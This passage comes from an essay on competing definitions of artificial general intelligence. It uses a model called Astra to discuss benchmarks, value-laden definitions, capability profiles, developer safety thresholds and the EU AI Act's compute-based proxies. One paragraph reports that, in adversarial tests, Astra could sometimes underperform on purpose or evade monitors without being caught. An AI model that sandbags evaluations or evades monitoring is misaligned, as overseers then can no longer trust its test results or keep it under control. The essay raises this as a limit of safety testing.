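Defenders of the Nature argument can answer that some people with severe amnesia still converse and reason well, and few of us would say they have lost their general intelligence. This is a good answer to anyone who treats memory as an absolute requirement. It is less persuasive if "general" means that a system can do almost any job a person can, since an employee who arrived each morning with no memory of working there would be unable to do most jobs. Forrester observed that Astra's learning ends with the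 session, which suggests that this problem remained in September.

Chen and his colleagues are right that many popular objections set a standard no human could meet, but their conclusion depends on how much breadth is enough. They compare machines with individual people, who all lack many skills. Someone who wants to know whether a machine can replace a whole department would require more breadth, without being wrong about what the machine can do.

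### Immature science or different values?

One explanation for this disagreement is that the science is young, and that research on intelligence will eventually refine the definition of "AGI" as zoology refined the definition of "fish". If so, people should gradually agree as the evidence improves, because some definitions will predict a machine's behaviour better than others.

The other explanation is that definitions of AGI reflect different values. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that these definitions contain social, political and ethical assumptions that are often presented as technical. A definition based on paid work, for example, can leave out a parent's unpaid care for a child, and one based on cognitive tasks leaves out a surgeon's manual skill. The paper calls for making such choices explicit and opening them to the people they affect.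 On this view, better measurements will not end the disagreement, because people value different things.

The Astra case gives some support to the first explanation. Part of the argument about ARC-AGI-3 was an ordinary scientific problem, and ARC Prize largely solved it by publishing both scores with the conditions clearly labelled. It also found that once a leading model understands how a game works, the model usually plays about as efficiently as people do. Before the test's release, ARC Prize's staff had thought that a model would need far more actions than a person, even in games it could solve. The evidence corrected a belief about how machines learn, as one would expect in a developing science.

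But better evidence would not have settled whether Astra is AGI. Forrester and ARC Prize accepted the same two scores and reached opposite conclusions. People's views of the Turing test shifted in a similar way. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* reports that for decades people considered passing it a strong sign of AGI. When GPT-4.5 passed, many of them concluded that the test measured something else. They may have learned this from evidence, since Jones and Bergen's experiment showed that the test relies on social style. They may also never have wanted a machine that seems human.

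The first explanation would be much stronger if machines' abilities rose and fell together, because almost any broad list of tasks would then produce nearly the same ranking, and the choice of list would hardly matter. Astra's results suggest that abilities do not move together closely enough for that. Astra scored far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, but Live Science reports that both scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index and that Astra did worse on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. One pair of models is weak evidence, and the settings may have differed, but anyone choosing between these two would have to decide which of those abilities mattered more.

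Values do not explain the whole dispute either. Even if everyone accepted the charter's definition, nobody could say whether Astra meets it, because most occupations lack the necessary tests. Some of the disagreement also comes from commercial interests. A chip-maker and a critic might share the same idea of intelligence and still have different reasons to announce its arrival.

The two explanations seem to apply at different points. Once people have agreed on the purpose, tasks and comparison group, research can bring their measurements closer together, as it did when ImageNet's testers corrected the labels. Research can also show that a proposed ability does not predict what people hoped it would. It cannot settle whether a government should count care work as much as accounting. Because the definitions serve different purposes, people using them will probably continue to reach different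 conclusions about the same machine.

### Acting without an agreed definition

Some researchers would rather drop AGI as a goal. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) argues that this goal creates an illusion of consensus, and calls for more specific goals chosen by a wider range of people. Developers, customers and governments still have to make decisions about general systems, and they can do so in at least three ways without settling what AGI means.

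A tester can report a profile of separate scores for separate abilities, with no total, as Google DeepMind proposes for its ten faculties. A hospital could then look at memory and social understanding, and a software company at reasoning and planning. The AGI Society's review also usefully marks which results come from the model itself and which abilities lack evidence.

The weakness of a profile is that a regulator who must permit or forbid a product still has to decide which scores matter and how high they must be. Profiles also allow selective quotation. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's launch posts highlighted FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-3 and Terminal-Bench, and the company said Astra led the field on all three. A reader who saw only those results would not have learned that Astra was weaker at office work.

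A developer can decide in advance what it will do if a model gains a particular dangerous ability. OpenAI's safety framework has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which Fried describes as the potential to find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level. The company delayed the release for more safety testing and limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers, and it did not have to decide first whether Astra was AGI.

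Such thresholds cover only the dangers on the list, which is a serious limit for general systems with new uses and tools. The company may also set the threshold, run the test and judge the result itself. A third problem is that the test works only if the model does its best. Business Standard reports that OpenAI found Astra could sometimes, in deliberately adversarial tests, underperform on purpose or evade monitors without being caught. A low score on a dangerous ability might then mean that the model lacks the ability or that it held back.

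**A proxy.** A law can use something easy to measure as a sign of something hard to measure. The European Union's AI Act has rules for "general-purpose" models, which display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That is a much lower bar than AGI, but it raises the same question of how wide is wide enough. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission therefore treats a model as general-purpose, as a rule, if it meets two conditions:

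- Its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.
- It can generate text, speech, images or video.

A second threshold, 10²⁵ operations, leads to a presumption that the model poses systemic risks, and to further duties for its developer.

The advantage of this proxy is that a developer can estimate the computing before training starts. A common approximation for language models is:

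training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens of text, the total is about 1.2 × 10²³, just over the first threshold. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on the same text, the total is 0.96 × 10²³, just under the threshold, though the two models would probably behave similarly.

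Computing also becomes a worse sign of ability as methods improve. If a new training method halved the operations needed, a developer could match the larger model with 0.6 × 10²³ and fall below the threshold. The higher threshold, 10²⁵, puts Astra in the same class as much weaker models. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, which together would pass that threshold in about three days if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Crossing it also does not trigger a check before release, because Europe has none, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

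Training compute also leaves out the computing a model does while answering. With the Standard harness, Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum reasoning effort than at medium, with the same training. And some models use a lot of compute to learn one task. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech, which is well over the threshold but does not count as general-purpose. To apply that exception, officials have to examine what the model can do and decide whether its range of tasks is wide enough.
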